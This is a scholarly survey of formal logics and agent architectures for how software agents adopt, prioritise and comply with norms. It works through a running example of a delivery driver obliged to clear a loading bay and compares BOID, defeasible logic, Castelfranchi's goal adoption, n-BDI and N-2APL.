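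The procedure's weakness is that it never looks ahead. Suppose x ranks obligations above desires, and wants a coffee more than it wants to take on a delivery of medicine. Drivers carrying medicine are obliged not to stop for coffee. At the start, that obligation doesn't apply because x has no medicine to deliver. So x first adds the coffee, then the delivery, and by the time the obligation applies, its conclusion contradicts one that x already has. x has now planned to violate an obligation to satisfy a desire, despite ranking obligations higher. To avoid this, it needs a way to go back and reconsider the coffee.

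### Proof as argument

Governatori and Rotolo (2008) follow the BOID architecture in *BIO Logical Agents*, but they use defeasible logic, in which proving something resembles winning an argument. A later version by Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2015), in *The Rationale behind the Concept of Goal*, gives the conditions in detail. Apart from conclusions that are among the facts from the start, x proves that q is an obligation, or an intention, as follows:

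1. x finds a rule of the right type for q and proves everything in its condition.
2. x considers every rule for ¬q that is of the same type, or of a type that takes precedence over it.
3. For each of these, x shows that part of its condition is not provable or that a stronger applicable rule for q defeats it.

The rules in steps 1 and 3 can be different. For example, the city's sign may give x an argument for clearing the bay, the depot's contrary instruction may be stronger than the sign, and a police officer's order to clear it may be stronger than the depot's instruction. x then proves the obligation to clear the bay, although the depot's instruction would have overridden the sign alone.

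Defeasible logic and BOID treat conflicts between equally strong rules differently. If the city and the depot rank equally, a BOID agent gets two extensions, one with the goal of leaving and one with the goal of staying. In defeasible logic, x proves neither goal. This result is cautious but not neutral in practice, because a driver with no goal leaves the van where it is, which is what the depot wants.

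The other main idea is rule conversion, which means using a rule of one type as if it were of another. If type X converts into type Y, then:

> From "a ⇒ b" as a rule of type X, and a as a conclusion of type Y, infer b as a conclusion of type Y.

In an example by Governatori and colleagues, Alice wants to visit John and believes that she brings chocolates when she visits him. If the logic allows conversion from beliefs to desires, she also wants to bring chocolates.

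This takes Alice from a goal to its expected effects, the pattern that looked like a mistake in rule (9). It also implies, again, that the patient who wants a filling wants the pain. Governatori and colleagues partly accept that result, arguing that the patient either knows the pain is necessary for getting better or is a masochist, and intends some pain in both cases. A designer who doesn't want such a result can add a stronger rule for the opposite. Suppose x intends to leave by ten and believes that the hospital's last box will then stay undelivered. By conversion, x also intends that the box stay undelivered, unless x has a stronger rule in favour of delivering it. With that rule, x intends both to leave by ten and to deliver the box, while believing that the first excludes the second. The logic prevents x from intending a sentence and its negation, but doesn't check whether x's intentions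 are jointly possible.

The conversion scheme is general, so a designer could also let obligation rules serve as intention rules. Under the norm "whoever uses the bay clears it by ten", if an agent x intends to use the bay, conversion gives x the intention to clear it. But if a colleague has left x's van there overnight, x only believes that the van is in the bay. In that case x has the obligation to clear the bay but not the intention, because conversion requires x to *intend* the rule's condition.

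### The trouble with social agents

Governatori and Rotolo define a social agent as one whose obligations override its intentions. They conclude that this notion either needs more complex computation or has philosophical drawbacks. The loading bay example shows how such a choice can arise.

Suppose x intends to run several errands before ten. Each is harmless alone, but x believes that certain pairs would keep the van in the bay past the deadline. If x is the simple kind of social agent, the obligation blocks only an intention that directly contradicts it, here the intention that the bay not be clear, so x still intends to run every errand. Although x doesn't intend to violate the norm, x intends a set of actions that x believes will violate it. It would be odd to call this driver social, or to excuse the lateness because x never intended it.

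A stricter social agent would go back and drop at least one errand from each troublesome pair. If x wants to keep as many errands as possible, deciding whether dropping a given number is enough is the vertex cover problem, a standard one in computer science that is NP-complete. With three errands, x can do this quickly, but a program with thousands of intentions may need a very long time.

### Goals as the best remaining option

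Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues write their sequences of acceptable outcomes as *outcome rules*, with the best outcome first and the symbol ⊙ between outcomes. On Saturdays, Alice has the rule

Saturday ⇒ visit John ⊙ visit her parents ⊙ watch a film

From this one list they derive four attitudes:

- Every outcome on the list is a *desire*, unless a stronger rule favours the opposite. Desires from different lists may conflict.
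- A *goal* is the most preferred outcome on the list. If a stronger rule has removed the first outcome, the next one takes its place.
- An *intention* is the best outcome that does not conflict with Alice's beliefs.
- A *social intention* is the best outcome that conflicts with neither her beliefs nor her obligations.

In their example, John is first away from home and later under house arrest, where the law forbids visits in the first weeks.

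| John's situation | Alice's goal | Her intention | Her social intention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At home | visit John | visit John | visit John |
| Away | visit John | visit her parents | visit her parents |
| Under house arrest | visit John | visit John | visit her parents |

The last row shows what Alice would do if she ignored the law and what she would do if she respected it. Whether she complies is up to her, or to her designer. BOID has to fix this choice in the priority order before the agent starts reasoning, whereas here the agent computes both answers and can compare them.

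Obligations can form lists as well. In one example, drivers must not cause damage, must compensate for any damage they cause, and face foreclosure if they don't pay. For the loading bay, the list would be q ⊙ s, meaning that x must clear the bay by ten or, failing that, phone the traffic office. The first obligation stays in force after x violates it, unlike in input/output logic with constraints, so the conclusions still show that x has done something wrong.

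Governatori and colleagues write that x moves down the list only if each earlier obligation is violated, but their formal definition is looser. It requires only that x has the earlier obligation and cannot prove that it is fulfilled. At half past nine x cannot prove that the bay will be clear by ten, so x already has to phone the office and report a delay that hasn't happened. The definition should require proof that the bay is not clear.

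The main technical result is that computing all of an agent's conclusions takes time proportional to the size of its theory, which is the number of rules plus the number of occurrences of simple sentences or their negations. The algorithm shrinks the theory as it runs. When it proves a sentence, it deletes that sentence from the conditions of other rules, discards rules that needed the opposite, and cuts off the parts of lists that no longer matter. This is a considerable advantage for a company with thousands of business rules, because comparable tasks take exponential time in many agent logics.

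The algorithm computes social intentions quickly, but this does not solve the problem of the social agent. Suppose "have a long coffee in the bay" is on x's list and x believes that this would keep the bay from being clear by ten. No rule forbids coffee as such, so the coffee becomes a social intention. The obligation blocks only the converted intention that the bay not be clear. x is therefore still a simple social agent. Checking only for direct contradictions helps keep the computation fast.

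Social intentions also leave out most of what people mean by adopting a norm. Only belief rules convert in this logic, so obligations can only remove options from x's lists. If no list contains phoning the traffic office, x doesn't form a social intention to phone, however clearly the city requires it. A driver with no plans could stay in the bay until noon and have only permissible intentions. The filter works for prohibitions such as the ban on visiting John, but an obligation to *do* something needs its own outcome rule.

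Governatori and colleagues acknowledge that the logic has no account of persistence or of dropping a goal once the agent reaches it. If the facts change, the algorithm recomputes everything, and the new intentions need not resemble the old ones. They also admit that translating ordinary language into the rules is notoriously hard.

### Exceptions attached to each norm

Priority orders and superiority relations settle conflicts by comparing rules. In their 2025 logic, Piazza and Sabatini instead write the exceptions into the norms themselves. Every step of a proof has two lists, one of what must be provable for the step to count and one of what must not be provable. Their example is the norm that a man who prays ought to wear Tefillin, the small leather boxes of Jewish prayer. Putting "it is night-time" on the second list adds an exception for the night.

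Facts and norms are on separate levels, and defaults apply to both. Suppose that adults have jobs unless they are university students, that people with jobs ought to file a tax form, and that students ought to pay tuition. If we know only that Mary is an adult, she ought to file the form. If she is also a student, we can no longer assume that she has a job, so the duty to file disappears. The tax norm needs no exception for students. This is useful for norm adoption because drivers, too, rely on assumptions about the facts, for instance that their watches are right.

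A more specific norm can override a general one, but only after someone edits the general one. For example, nobody ought to kill the dog Fido unless Fido is attacking a child. Piazza and Sabatini get this result by comparing the two norms and copying the specific norm's condition into the general norm's exceptions. A system of 100 norms has 4,950 pairs to compare, although the norms in most pairs will be unrelated.

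The method is also sensitive to small errors. In another example, the norm is that diners ought not to eat with their fingers unless the meal is asparagus. The printed formula gives the exception as "the meal is *not* asparagus", which would forbid eating asparagus with one's fingers and permit it for every other meal. This is surely a misprint, since the negation is correct in the Fido and Tefillin examples.

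Piazza and Sabatini prove that their calculus derives an obligation exactly when it belongs to at least one extension. They defend this credulous standard by arguing that a sceptic would discard viable obligations too early. For the city and the depot, this means x can derive the duty to leave and the duty to stay, but not the duty to do both, and the logic leaves the choice between them open.

They also show that adding a norm can enlarge an extension but never destroys it. A new by-law that contradicts an old one therefore leaves the old duty derivable, unless someone also adds an exception to the old norm. This fits poorly with their opening remark that new norms can override or invalidate earlier ones. Anyone using the logic for legislation that changes would have to maintain the exceptions by hand.

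One optional rule resembles the step from ends to means in rule (1). It derives "one ought to cycle" from "one ought not to pollute" and "if one cycles, one does not pollute". But people who stay in bed don't pollute either, so the rule also derives a duty to stay in bed. Rule (1) also produces too many means, but only as candidate goals, whereas this rule makes them obligations.

The logic derives obligations and permissions but has no operators for belief or goals. To describe adoption, it would need a new type of conclusion for goals and a default that leads from "x ought to bring about q" to "x has the goal q". The framework could include such a type, since Piazza and Sabatini consider adding a separate one for prohibitions.

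### Does the agent still need a goal of its own?

Unlike rule (12), Obligation 1 in the BOID example has no condition about what x wants. If x's van is in the bay, it produces the goal of clearing the bay, even for a driver who has never heard of permits. Three simple cases show how far the accounts differ. In each, x recognises the norm and has no relevant rules beyond those described.

| Driver x | Rule (12) | BOID, obligations first | BOID, desires first | Social intention (2015) |
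| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wants nothing that bears on the bay | no goal | goal of clearing it | goal of clearing it | none to clear it |
| wants a long coffee there | no goal | goal of clearing it | no such goal | none to clear it |
| wants the permit and believes that clearing the bay helps | goal of clearing it | goal of clearing it | goal of clearing it | none to clear it |

One could reply that BOID keeps the autonomy postulate, the principle that an agent adopts new goals only as means to old ones, but places the agent's own ends in the priority order. On this view, an agent that ranks obligations above desires has a standing preference for being law-abiding, and each obligation it fulfils serves that preference.

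The first row of the table counts against this reply. When nothing opposes the obligation, x gets the goal of clearing the bay under all 24 orders, including those that put desires first. Under the postulate, an autonomous driver who has nothing to gain from the norm has no goal of obeying it, even when nothing conflicts with it. No order of the four sets produces such a driver, because the order only settles conflicts.

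A priority order also behaves differently from a goal. If the city abolishes permits, a driver who obeyed for the sake of a permit loses the normative goal under rule (12), but the BOID driver keeps it because none of the rules mentions permits. And x can never achieve the ranking "obligations above desires" and then stop pursuing it.

A better defence of the postulate is that x's obligation set may include only norms that x has already accepted for its own reasons, much as the agents of López y López and colleagues accept a society's norms when they join. BOID is then compatible with the postulate, but it describes how an agent chooses among norms it has already adopted. If the set contains every norm that x recognises, BOID does describe adoption, but it drops the postulate. We can't tell from the procedure which reading is right, because the rules look the same either way.

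The language of the 2015 logic can express both positions, because the condition of an outcome rule may itself contain obligations and goals. Let i be "the drivers' fulfilling the norm contributes to the permit", and let G(p) mean that the permit is one of x's goals:

- O(q) ⇒ q. If clearing the bay is obligatory, it is an acceptable outcome for x.
- O(q), G(p), i ⇒ q. If clearing the bay is obligatory, x has the goal of getting the permit, and fulfilling the norm contributes to it, then clearing the bay is an acceptable outcome for x.

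The second rule is close to rule (12), but it is a default, so the hospital's box can block it before x forms the goal. Rule (12) produces the goal first and leaves the conflict for later. The first rule drops the postulate for this one norm. A designer can therefore choose a rule for each norm, and give a program the first rule for traffic signs and the second for requests from the depot.

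## Can the logics tell duty from fear of punishment?

To an observer, a program that clears the bay because the rule requires it looks the same as one that wants to avoid a fine. One driver leaves by ten because the city is entitled to demand it, another because a warden comes round at five past, and a third because a blocked bay holds up the whole street. Rule (12), under which an agent adopts a norm as a means to something else it wants, best fits the driver who fears the warden.

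Castelfranchi, who helped to write rule (12), describes norms quite differently in 2013. In this later view, adopting a norm is ideally "terminal", meaning that it serves no further purpose. Sanctions are only for the "sub-ideal" case, since the authority issuing a norm does not want anyone to violate it. Likewise, a soldier should obey a general's order because it comes from the right person, not out of friendship, pity, fear or desire for money. Following the order because it seems like a good one does not count as obedience either.

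He also explains why a society should care about drivers' motives and not only whether they comply. A driver with a sense of duty needs no warden, because people can hardly hide what they do from themselves. This makes enforcement cheaper, and each willing act of obedience also strengthens the authority behind the norm.

### Wanting something because someone else wants it

In symbols, Castelfranchi's definition of goal adoption, under which x wants q only while x believes that y does, is:

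GOALx(q|BELx(GOALy(q)))

Castelfranchi distinguishes three reasons for an agent x to adopt the goal of another agent y. In altruistic adoption, x has no further goal that helping y would serve. In instrumental adoption, x helps y as part of a selfish plan, as Adam Smith's baker supplies dinner to get paid. In cooperation, x and y need each other to reach a common goal, so a cooperator who cheats defeats their own goal, whereas the baker might gain by cheating a customer.

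The definition excludes the driver who agrees with the rule, because that driver would want the bay clear even if the city did not. It includes the other two. The frightened driver also wants the bay clear only while the city does, because the fines would stop if the city lost interest.

*Adhesion* is stronger. Here y also wants x to adopt the goal, and x does so partly for that reason. Castelfranchi defines this in words. If ADOPTx(y,q) abbreviates the formula above, one way to write it is:

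GOALx(ADOPTx(y,q)|BELx(GOALy(ADOPTx(y,q))))

This formula must be paired with ADOPTx(y,q), because an agent can want to have a goal without having it. For example, a driver may sincerely wish to care about the city's rules without actually caring about them.

Adhesion distinguishes responding to a request from helping someone unasked, but people also adhere to favours, prayers and threats. Castelfranchi's example of a bus seat shows what is still missing. A pregnant woman wants another passenger's seat and believes that she has a right to it, although no official rule says so. The passenger might get up for several reasons:

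- The bus has reached the passenger's stop. The seat is free, but the passenger has adopted nothing.
- The passenger feels pity, is flirting, is afraid of her or accepts two dollars. Now the passenger has adopted her goal, but has not acknowledged a right.
- The passenger believes that she is entitled to the seat and gets up in order to respect that.

Only the last gives her what she wants. She owes gratitude for a favour, but if the seat is hers by right she owes nothing, and a passenger who refuses is in her debt. So the social consequences differ, even though she sits down in both cases.

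### Can respect be the further goal?

A defender of rule (12) can reply that respect for norms is itself something an agent wants. Let h be "x keeps the city's rules" and f "x gets a fine". With x's own obedience as the means, the dutiful and the frightened driver then have these goals:

- Duty: N-GOALx(OBTx(q)|GOALx(h) ∧ INSTR(OBTx(q),h))
- Fear: N-GOALx(OBTx(q)|GOALx(¬f) ∧ INSTR(OBTx(q),¬f))

Castelfranchi partly supports this reply. He writes that obedience has a "higher-goal", respect for the authority, and denies only that this goal serves any other. Rule (12) allows such a goal, since every chain of means has to end in something x wants for its own sake, so the dispute is about which goal ends the chain.

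If h meant "x obeys the city out of respect", OBTx(q) would not be enough to bring h about, because the frightened driver fulfils the norm too. The means would have to be "fulfilling the norm out of respect", which already contains the motive that the formula is supposed to explain. If h means only that x keeps the rules, the formula is not circular, but a driver might want to keep the rules only to avoid fines. To express duty, the logic therefore has to add that x wants h unconditionally, written GOALx(h|⊤), where ⊤ is always true.

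Rule (12) and Castelfranchi's 2013 sequence also differ in timing. The rule requires x to have a further goal before forming the normative goal, while in the sequence x forms the normative goal first and then considers motives for and against obeying. Castelfranchi's agent can therefore adopt a norm without a further goal, and its other goals matter only when it decides whether to comply.

### Agreeing with the rule

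Rule (14) of the 1998 paper covers the driver who thinks the rule sensible. Here what the norm requires is itself useful to x, and the paper calls this internalising the norm. Let w be "deliveries in the street run on time". In simplified notation, with the conclusion written as a candidate goal, the rule is:

BELx(OyX(q)) ∧ BELx(INSTR(q,w) ∧ GOALx(w|r)) → C-GOALx(q|GOALx(w|r) ∧ INSTR(q,w))

In rule (12), the means was the drivers' fulfilment of the norm. The means is now q, a clear bay, so it does not matter who clears it.

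The first premise, the normative belief, does no work:

1. From the second premise, x believes INSTR(q,w) and believes GOALx(w|r).
2. If x is right about its own goals, GOALx(w|r) is true.
3. Rule (1), which turns believed means into candidate goals, then gives C-GOALx(q|GOALx(w|r) ∧ INSTR(q,w)).

A driver who had never seen the sign would form the same goal. Belief in the norm plays no part in forming it, so the goal is hard to call normative. Putting N-GOAL in the conclusion would relabel the goal without changing the driver's reason for having it.

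The norm does matter, though, if leaving by ten helps the street only because other drivers, knowing the rule, arrive at ten and expect a space. Then x believes a clear bay is useful partly because x believes in the norm. Many traffic rules work like this, and drivers who keep to the right for safety are following a norm in a fuller sense than drivers who would have done the same without it. Rule (14) does not distinguish them, because it has no premise connecting OyX(q) to INSTR(q,w).

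Calling rule (14) "internalising" can also confuse readers, because Castelfranchi (2013) says people internalise norms when they acquire the goal of obeying them for its own sake. The dutiful driver has that goal, but rule (14) describes the driver who agrees.

Three changes at the loading bay are enough to tell the motives apart. In each case, x knows about the change and has only one motive.

| What changes | Duty | Fear of a fine | Agreement |
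| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The city keeps the rule but stops fining | goal continues | goal ends | goal continues |
| The city repeals the rule and the fine | goal ends | goal ends | goal continues |
| Deliveries move to another street, but the rule and the fine remain | goal continues | goal continues | goal ends |

These results follow from the conditions after the stroke, provided that "keeping the city's rules" covers only rules still in force. Real drivers usually have mixed motives, and a driver with all three goals would keep at least one of them in every row.

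### The city as an opponent

In *Fulfilling or violating obligations in normative multiagent systems*, Boella and Van der Torre (2004) argue that a theory of rational decisions has to distinguish the many reasons why agents fulfil or violate obligations. They start with an agent's motivations, then add its abilities and beliefs. Their related model in *Constitutive Norms in the Design of Normative Multiagent Systems* treats the normative system as an agent too, with its own beliefs, desires and goals. They justify this metaphor by saying that the members of a society delegate some of their goals to the system. A driver, for example, can then predict the city's reaction as a player predicts an opponent's move.

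Their rules resemble those of the BOID agent, but here obligation is not a basic notion. Let c be "x's van is in the bay this morning" and v "the city treats the blocked bay as a violation by x". In circumstances c, driver x is obliged to bring about q, with the fine f as the sanction, exactly when six conditions hold:

1. If c, the city desires q, has it as a goal and has assigned that goal to x.
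2. If c and ¬q, the city desires v and has it as a goal.
3. The city desires ¬v. It would prefer that there were no violations.
4. If c and v, the city desires f and has it as a goal.
5. If c, the city desires ¬f, so it does not fine people for nothing.
6. If c, x desires ¬f.

The link between obligation and violation comes from Alan Ross Anderson, who reduced "q is obligatory" to "necessarily, if q is false, there is a violation". Boella and van der Torre weaken this link by stating their conditions in terms of what the city wants, so the city may still overlook a violation or leave the driver unpunished.

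Suppose x considers staying for a long coffee. In this model goals take priority over desires, so the city's goals of recording a violation and imposing a fine outweigh its desires to do neither. x foresees the fine and leaves out of fear if avoiding it matters more to x than the coffee. The model represents duty by letting an agent's priorities also include other agents' goals. A dutiful driver ranks the city's goal of a clear bay above the coffee, without thinking about the fine. A driver who agrees with the rule has their own desire for a clear bay.

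So the model separates the three motives, but condition 6 is odd in a definition of obligation. If x's employer pays all fines and x does not mind them, condition 6 is false and x has no obligation to clear the bay. Even a dutiful driver, who can ignore the fine when deciding what to do, must dislike it to have the duty. Someone who shares Castelfranchi's view would drop condition 6 from the definition and treat it as a fact about which drivers the fine can influence.

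Exceptions also affect dutiful and frightened agents differently. In Boella and van der Torre's example, nobody may enter a fenced field unless it is near a river. One design of this exception adds a permission, meaning the system has a stronger goal of not treating entry to riverside fields as a violation. The other uses "constitutive" norms, which define what counts as what. A fenced field counts as property unless it is near a river, and the ban covers only property. Boella and van der Torre call the two designs equivalent because they produce the same violations.

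The two designs are equivalent for an agent that fears punishment, but they differ for one that follows the system's goals out of duty. Under the first design, the system still has the goal that nobody enter the riverside field and waives only the violation, so the dutiful agent would stay out even though it is allowed to enter. Under the second, the field is not property, so the goal does not apply and the dutiful agent walks in. (Boella and van der Torre's calculation lists the goal under both designs, but its condition is false in the second, so this is probably a slip.) A city that wants conscientious drivers to use an exemption for vans carrying medicine should therefore define those vans as outside the rule.

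### A list of reasons

Lopez y Lopez (2003), in *Social Power and Norms*, uses Z, a language for specifying software that is based on set theory and first-order logic. The thesis lists eight reasons for an agent to adopt a norm:

- Another agent threatens it.
- It gets something in exchange.
- It belongs to a group whose members support one another.
- It is returning past help.
- The issuer has authority over it.
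- It owes a penalty.
- It owes someone a reward.
- The norm's goals are already among its responsibilities.

The specification joins these with "or", so any one of them is enough. Agreement with the norm is not on the list. Authority is the closest to duty, but it counts only while the agent has a reason to stay in the society, either because membership serves its important goals or because it has ties to other members. Lopez y Lopez states that adopting a norm is never an end in itself.

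The thesis's sixth reason, "punished adoption", is an offender's acceptance of the penalty for a norm already violated, rather than fear of punishment. For example, a late driver takes on the goal of paying the fine.

When x adopts a norm, the specification adds it to x's set of norms without recording why x adopted it. A driver who adopted the norm as part of an exchange and one who adopted it in obedience to authority therefore have the same entry. Rule (12), by contrast, keeps the reason in the goal's condition, so x can drop the goal when the reason no longer holds.

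*A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, by López y López, Luck and d'Inverno, allows an agent to adopt a norm as an end. The agent must be an addressee of the norm, must not have adopted it already, and must recognise its issuer as an authority. An agent that meets only these three conditions is dutiful. For its decision to count as autonomous, it must also have a reason to stay in the society.

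Fear of a fine enters later, when the agent decides whether to comply. Lopez y Lopez defines several strategies for this. A "social" agent fulfils all its norms, whatever they cost. A "fearful" one fulfils every norm that has a punishment attached, even a punishment that would not affect any of its goals. A "pressured" agent is more discerning:

| | The punishment would hinder x's goals | The punishment would not |
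| --- | --- | --- |
| Obeying hinders none of x's goals | comply | do not comply |
| Obeying hinders some of x's goals | comply if the punishment would hinder more important ones | do not comply |

A pressured driver leaves the bay if the coffee has an importance of 4 and the fine would hinder a goal of importance 6. If the employer pays the fine, the same driver rejects the norm, even on a morning when leaving by ten would hinder none of the driver's goals.

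The strategies thus separate duty from fear, but they show agreement only indirectly. Suppose a pressured driver faces no fine but already has the goal of a clear bay. The driver rejects the norm but keeps the goal, so the van still leaves by ten. This result is odd but accurate, because the driver conforms to the norm without obeying it.

| Account | Duty | Fear of a fine | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
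| 1998 rules | rule (12), with rule-keeping wanted for its own sake | rule (12), with avoiding the fine as the goal | rule (14), or just rule (1) |
| Boella and van der Torre | x gives priority to the city's goal | x gives priority to avoiding the fine | x has its own desire for a clear bay |
| Lopez y Lopez | "social" strategy | "pressured" strategy | x's own goal, with the norm rejected |

The 1998 notation best distinguishes the three over time, because each goal includes the condition under which it ends. But this works only if we add an unconditional goal of obeying the rules, which the 1998 rules do not supply. Boella and van der Torre's model better predicts what a driver who fears the fine will do, because it includes the city's decision to impose it.

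Motives for violations also matter to institutions. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) separates an agent's reasoning about whether to obey from what the governing system can observe. Its architecture monitors behaviour, assesses the type of disobedience and chooses a response. For instance, it sanctions trolls and gives them no say in reform, while it sanctions another type of disobedience but also records it as a sign that the rule may need changing. A city would have to infer the type from conduct, even though a van parked in protest looks much like one parked out of spite.

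### How duty develops

Research on socialisation suggests that these architectures capture internalisation poorly, because they describe agents whose motives are already formed. BOID keeps obligations and desires in separate sets, and nothing moves between them. It does not model childhood, shame or pride, or how an agent comes to see a norm as part of who it is.

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, describes a gradual transition instead. At first people follow a rule only because of rewards and punishments. Next they follow it to avoid shame or to feel proud. Later they accept its purpose, as when someone exercises because they value being healthy. Finally the rule becomes part of their identity. A BOID obligation gets no further than the second of these stages, because it remains something that society wants and the agent may not.

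The third stage is close to rule (14), so the 1998 paper's use of "internalising" has some support in psychology. Castelfranchi's ideal subject fits the scale less well, because this subject obeys a norm without needing to accept its purpose. Deci and Ryan regard a person as autonomous when a norm has become their own, whereas a BOID agent is autonomous because it can put its desires above its obligations.

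A child who keeps a rule to avoid punishment has the goal h on the condition GOALx(¬f) ∧ INSTR(h,¬f), while an adult with a sense of duty has the same goal on the condition ⊤, which always holds. None of the 1998 rules allows an agent to drop the first condition and keep the goal. Rule (1) creates goals only as means to other goals, so it cannot produce one that x wants for its own sake.

Castelfranchi calls it a paradox that people use sanctions to teach one another to obey for reasons other than avoiding sanctions. He thinks punishment can do this because it is mainly a message that the act is bad. A designer might therefore add a rule that removes the condition after enough fines, but the rule would sometimes get the direction of the change wrong, because psychologists have found that sanctions, and even rewards, can weaken people's own motivation.

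## Have agents built on these rules been run and tested?

Conte, Castelfranchi and Dignum published their 1998 rules without an implementation and left testing to simulation. Several groups have since built agents that take on norms. These agents mostly keep the sequence from normative belief to goal to action, but replace the formulas with things that are easier to compute, such as degrees, priorities and rewards.

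A theorem about the formalism holds for any program that implements it correctly. A prototype shows only that the rules can run, and a simulation shows what agents did in the situations tested.

### Norms with degrees of certainty

Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Towards a Normative BDI Architecture for Norm Compliance*, describe n-BDI, a belief-desire-intention agent with extra stores for norms. Each store, or "context", has its own logic:

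- Beliefs, desires and intentions each have a context. The agent records desires for something and desires against it separately.
- The norm acquisition context holds the norms that the agent thinks are in force.
- The norm compliance context holds those that apply to the agent right now.

Every entry has a degree between 0 and 1. Bridge rules connect the contexts by drawing a conclusion in one from premises in others. They serve the same purpose as the 1998 implications that mix belief, goal and obligation.

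One bridge rule activates a norm. Suppose driver x is sure to degree 0.9 that the ten o'clock rule is in force, to degree 1 that x's van is in the bay, and to degree 0.8 that the rule has not expired. With equal weights, the evidence that the norm is active is their average, 0.9. The driver then averages this with x's willingness to comply. An egoist's willingness is 1 if it has any desire for what the norm requires, and 0 otherwise. If x is an egoist who desires a clear bay to degree 0.3, x's willingness is 1, and the active norm gets degree (0.9 + 1)/2 = 0.95.

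Another bridge rule carries the norm into the desires. If the active obligation has degree ρ, and x's desires for and against a clear bay have degrees d⁺ and d⁻, the new degrees are:

- for: max(ρ, d⁺)
- against: min(d⁻, 1 − max(ρ, d⁺))

Suppose x also dislikes clearing the bay to degree 0.6, because of the long coffee. The desire for a clear bay rises from 0.3 to 0.95. The agent cuts the dislike from 0.6 to 0.05 so that the two degrees add up to no more than 1, without weighing the dislike against the norm.

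The rule gives a strange result for an egoist who has no desire for a clear bay:

| | Some desire for a clear bay | No desire for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Desires before (for / against) | 0.3 / 0.6 | 0 / 0.6 |
| Evidence that the norm is active | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Willingness | 1 | 0 |
| Degree of the active norm | 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Desires after (for / against) | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.45 / 0.55 |

Criado and colleagues write that an egoist accepts only norms that benefit its goals, but here the unwilling egoist ends up with a desire of 0.45 to obey. Before the agent changes its desires, it checks whether its active norms are coherent with its beliefs and with one another, and may reject some norms, but it does not compare them with its desires. Multiplying evidence by willingness, instead of averaging them, would give the intended desire of zero.

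The problem gets worse if the new desire lasts until the next morning. The egoist then has some desire for a clear bay, so its willingness is 1 and the norm's degree rises to 0.95, even though the egoist's reason for obeying the norm came from the norm itself.

Much of rule (12) is missing from n-BDI. An egoist in n-BDI has to desire what the norm requires, whereas under rule (12) it is enough that fulfilling the norm serves some other goal, such as getting the permit. The desire that the norm produces in n-BDI also has no condition attached. If the city repeals the rule, the norm leaves the compliance context, but neither bridge rule lowers that desire.

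The paper on n-BDI does not evaluate the architecture. Criado Pacheco's thesis, *Using Norms To Control Open Multi-Agent Systems*, later implemented it in Jason, an agent programming language, and tested it in a simulated burning building. The thesis compares an n-BDI fireman with one that has no norms and one constrained by norms, by the percentage of victims and firemen who survive. This tests the decision procedure as a whole, so even if n-BDI clearly did better, that would not show that the bridge rules are right.

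### Choosing under deadlines

*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a programming language for agents that must choose between goals, norms and sanctions when time is short. An organisation tells the agent what it must bring about, the deadline, and the sanction for failing. The agent immediately adds the obligation to its goals, with a priority that depends on how important avoiding the sanction is.

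N-2APL agents therefore make no separate decision about adopting a norm. Alechina and colleagues add that these agents act to avoid sanctions rather than to fulfil obligations, so they all resemble the driver who leaves because of the warden.

The agent knows how long each of its plans takes. Some plans need its full attention and cannot overlap with one another, while others can run in parallel. It goes through the plans from the highest priority to the lowest and keeps each one that fits without making a plan it has already chosen miss its deadline. It also drops any plan that would violate a higher-priority prohibition.

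At half past nine, driver x might have three jobs that need full attention:

| Job, by priority | Time needed | Deadline | Would finish at | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliver the hospital's box | 25 minutes | 10:00 | 9:55 | keep |
| Move the van, to avoid a fine | 10 minutes | 10:00 | 10:05 | drop |
| Fill in the day's forms | 15 minutes | 10:30 | 10:10 | keep |

So x delivers the box, fills in the forms and accepts the fine. Priorities are only a ranking, so no number of smaller fines could outweigh the hospital's box. Once x drops the plan to move the van, the fine is certain, so x has no reason to move it at five past ten either.

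Alechina and colleagues prove that finding the best possible set of plans is NP-complete, so an agent cannot, in general, find it quickly. They therefore use a weaker standard, under which an agent may leave out a plan only if the plan is impossible in itself, clashes with chosen plans of equal or higher priority, or violates a prohibition of equal or higher priority. N-2APL agents meet this standard in time that grows with the square of the number of plans.

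The difference shows up when priorities are equal. Suppose x has thirty minutes and three obligations, one that takes the full thirty minutes and two that take fifteen minutes each. Fulfilling only the long one meets the weaker standard, even though x could have fulfilled both short ones instead.

Further theorems show why the language is so restricted. Even the weaker standard becomes intractable if prohibitions can have clock-time deadlines, so the language excludes ordinary rules such as "no vans in the bay until six". A plan that needs full attention must also need it for its whole length, and the agent must be able to carry out physical actions in parallel. Without these restrictions, the agent either fails the weaker standard or faces an intractable problem. These results are all about the formalism, and the paper reports no experiments. The speed result is also weaker than that for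 the defeasible logic that computes its conclusions in linear time, but that logic does not schedule anything.

Shams, De Vos and colleagues (2017), in *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)*, use numbers instead of an order. Their example is an agent that plans the response to an earthquake. Running a hospital is worth 25 and organising a camp for survivors 18. Building a shelter too soon after a shock costs 5, and failing to stop the water supply after someone detects poison costs 10. If the agent could run the hospital only by keeping the water on, it would gain 25 − 10 = 15, so it would violate the norm. (Whether anyone should run a hospital on poisoned water is another matter, and depends on who chose the numbers.)

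Shams and colleagues implemented their model as a logic program and proved the implementation sound and complete, meaning the program finds every solution the model allows and no others. This is a stronger guarantee than a demonstration gives, but it covers only whether the program matches the model, not whether the agent's plans are good.

In the prototype described in Glaze and Inclezan (2025), *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents*, a human controller, rather than the agent, sets how strictly the agent follows norms. The controller can change the setting later, for instance to allow more risk in an urgent rescue. The prototype simulates the agent's plans under each setting so that policy makers can see unwanted consequences and revise their rules. The autonomy postulate does not apply to such an agent, because its attitude to norms depends on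 the controller and not on its own goals.

### Norms that no agent can keep

The 1998 rules stop once an agent has decided to comply. *A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis and colleagues, 2015) starts there and is about whether the agent can keep its norms.

The norms are rules about single steps, such as "if the family enters now, leave next". At each step, the agent takes an action it would have taken anyway, if one complies with all the norms. Otherwise, it takes any other action that complies, which may be just waiting. If no action complies, it stops.

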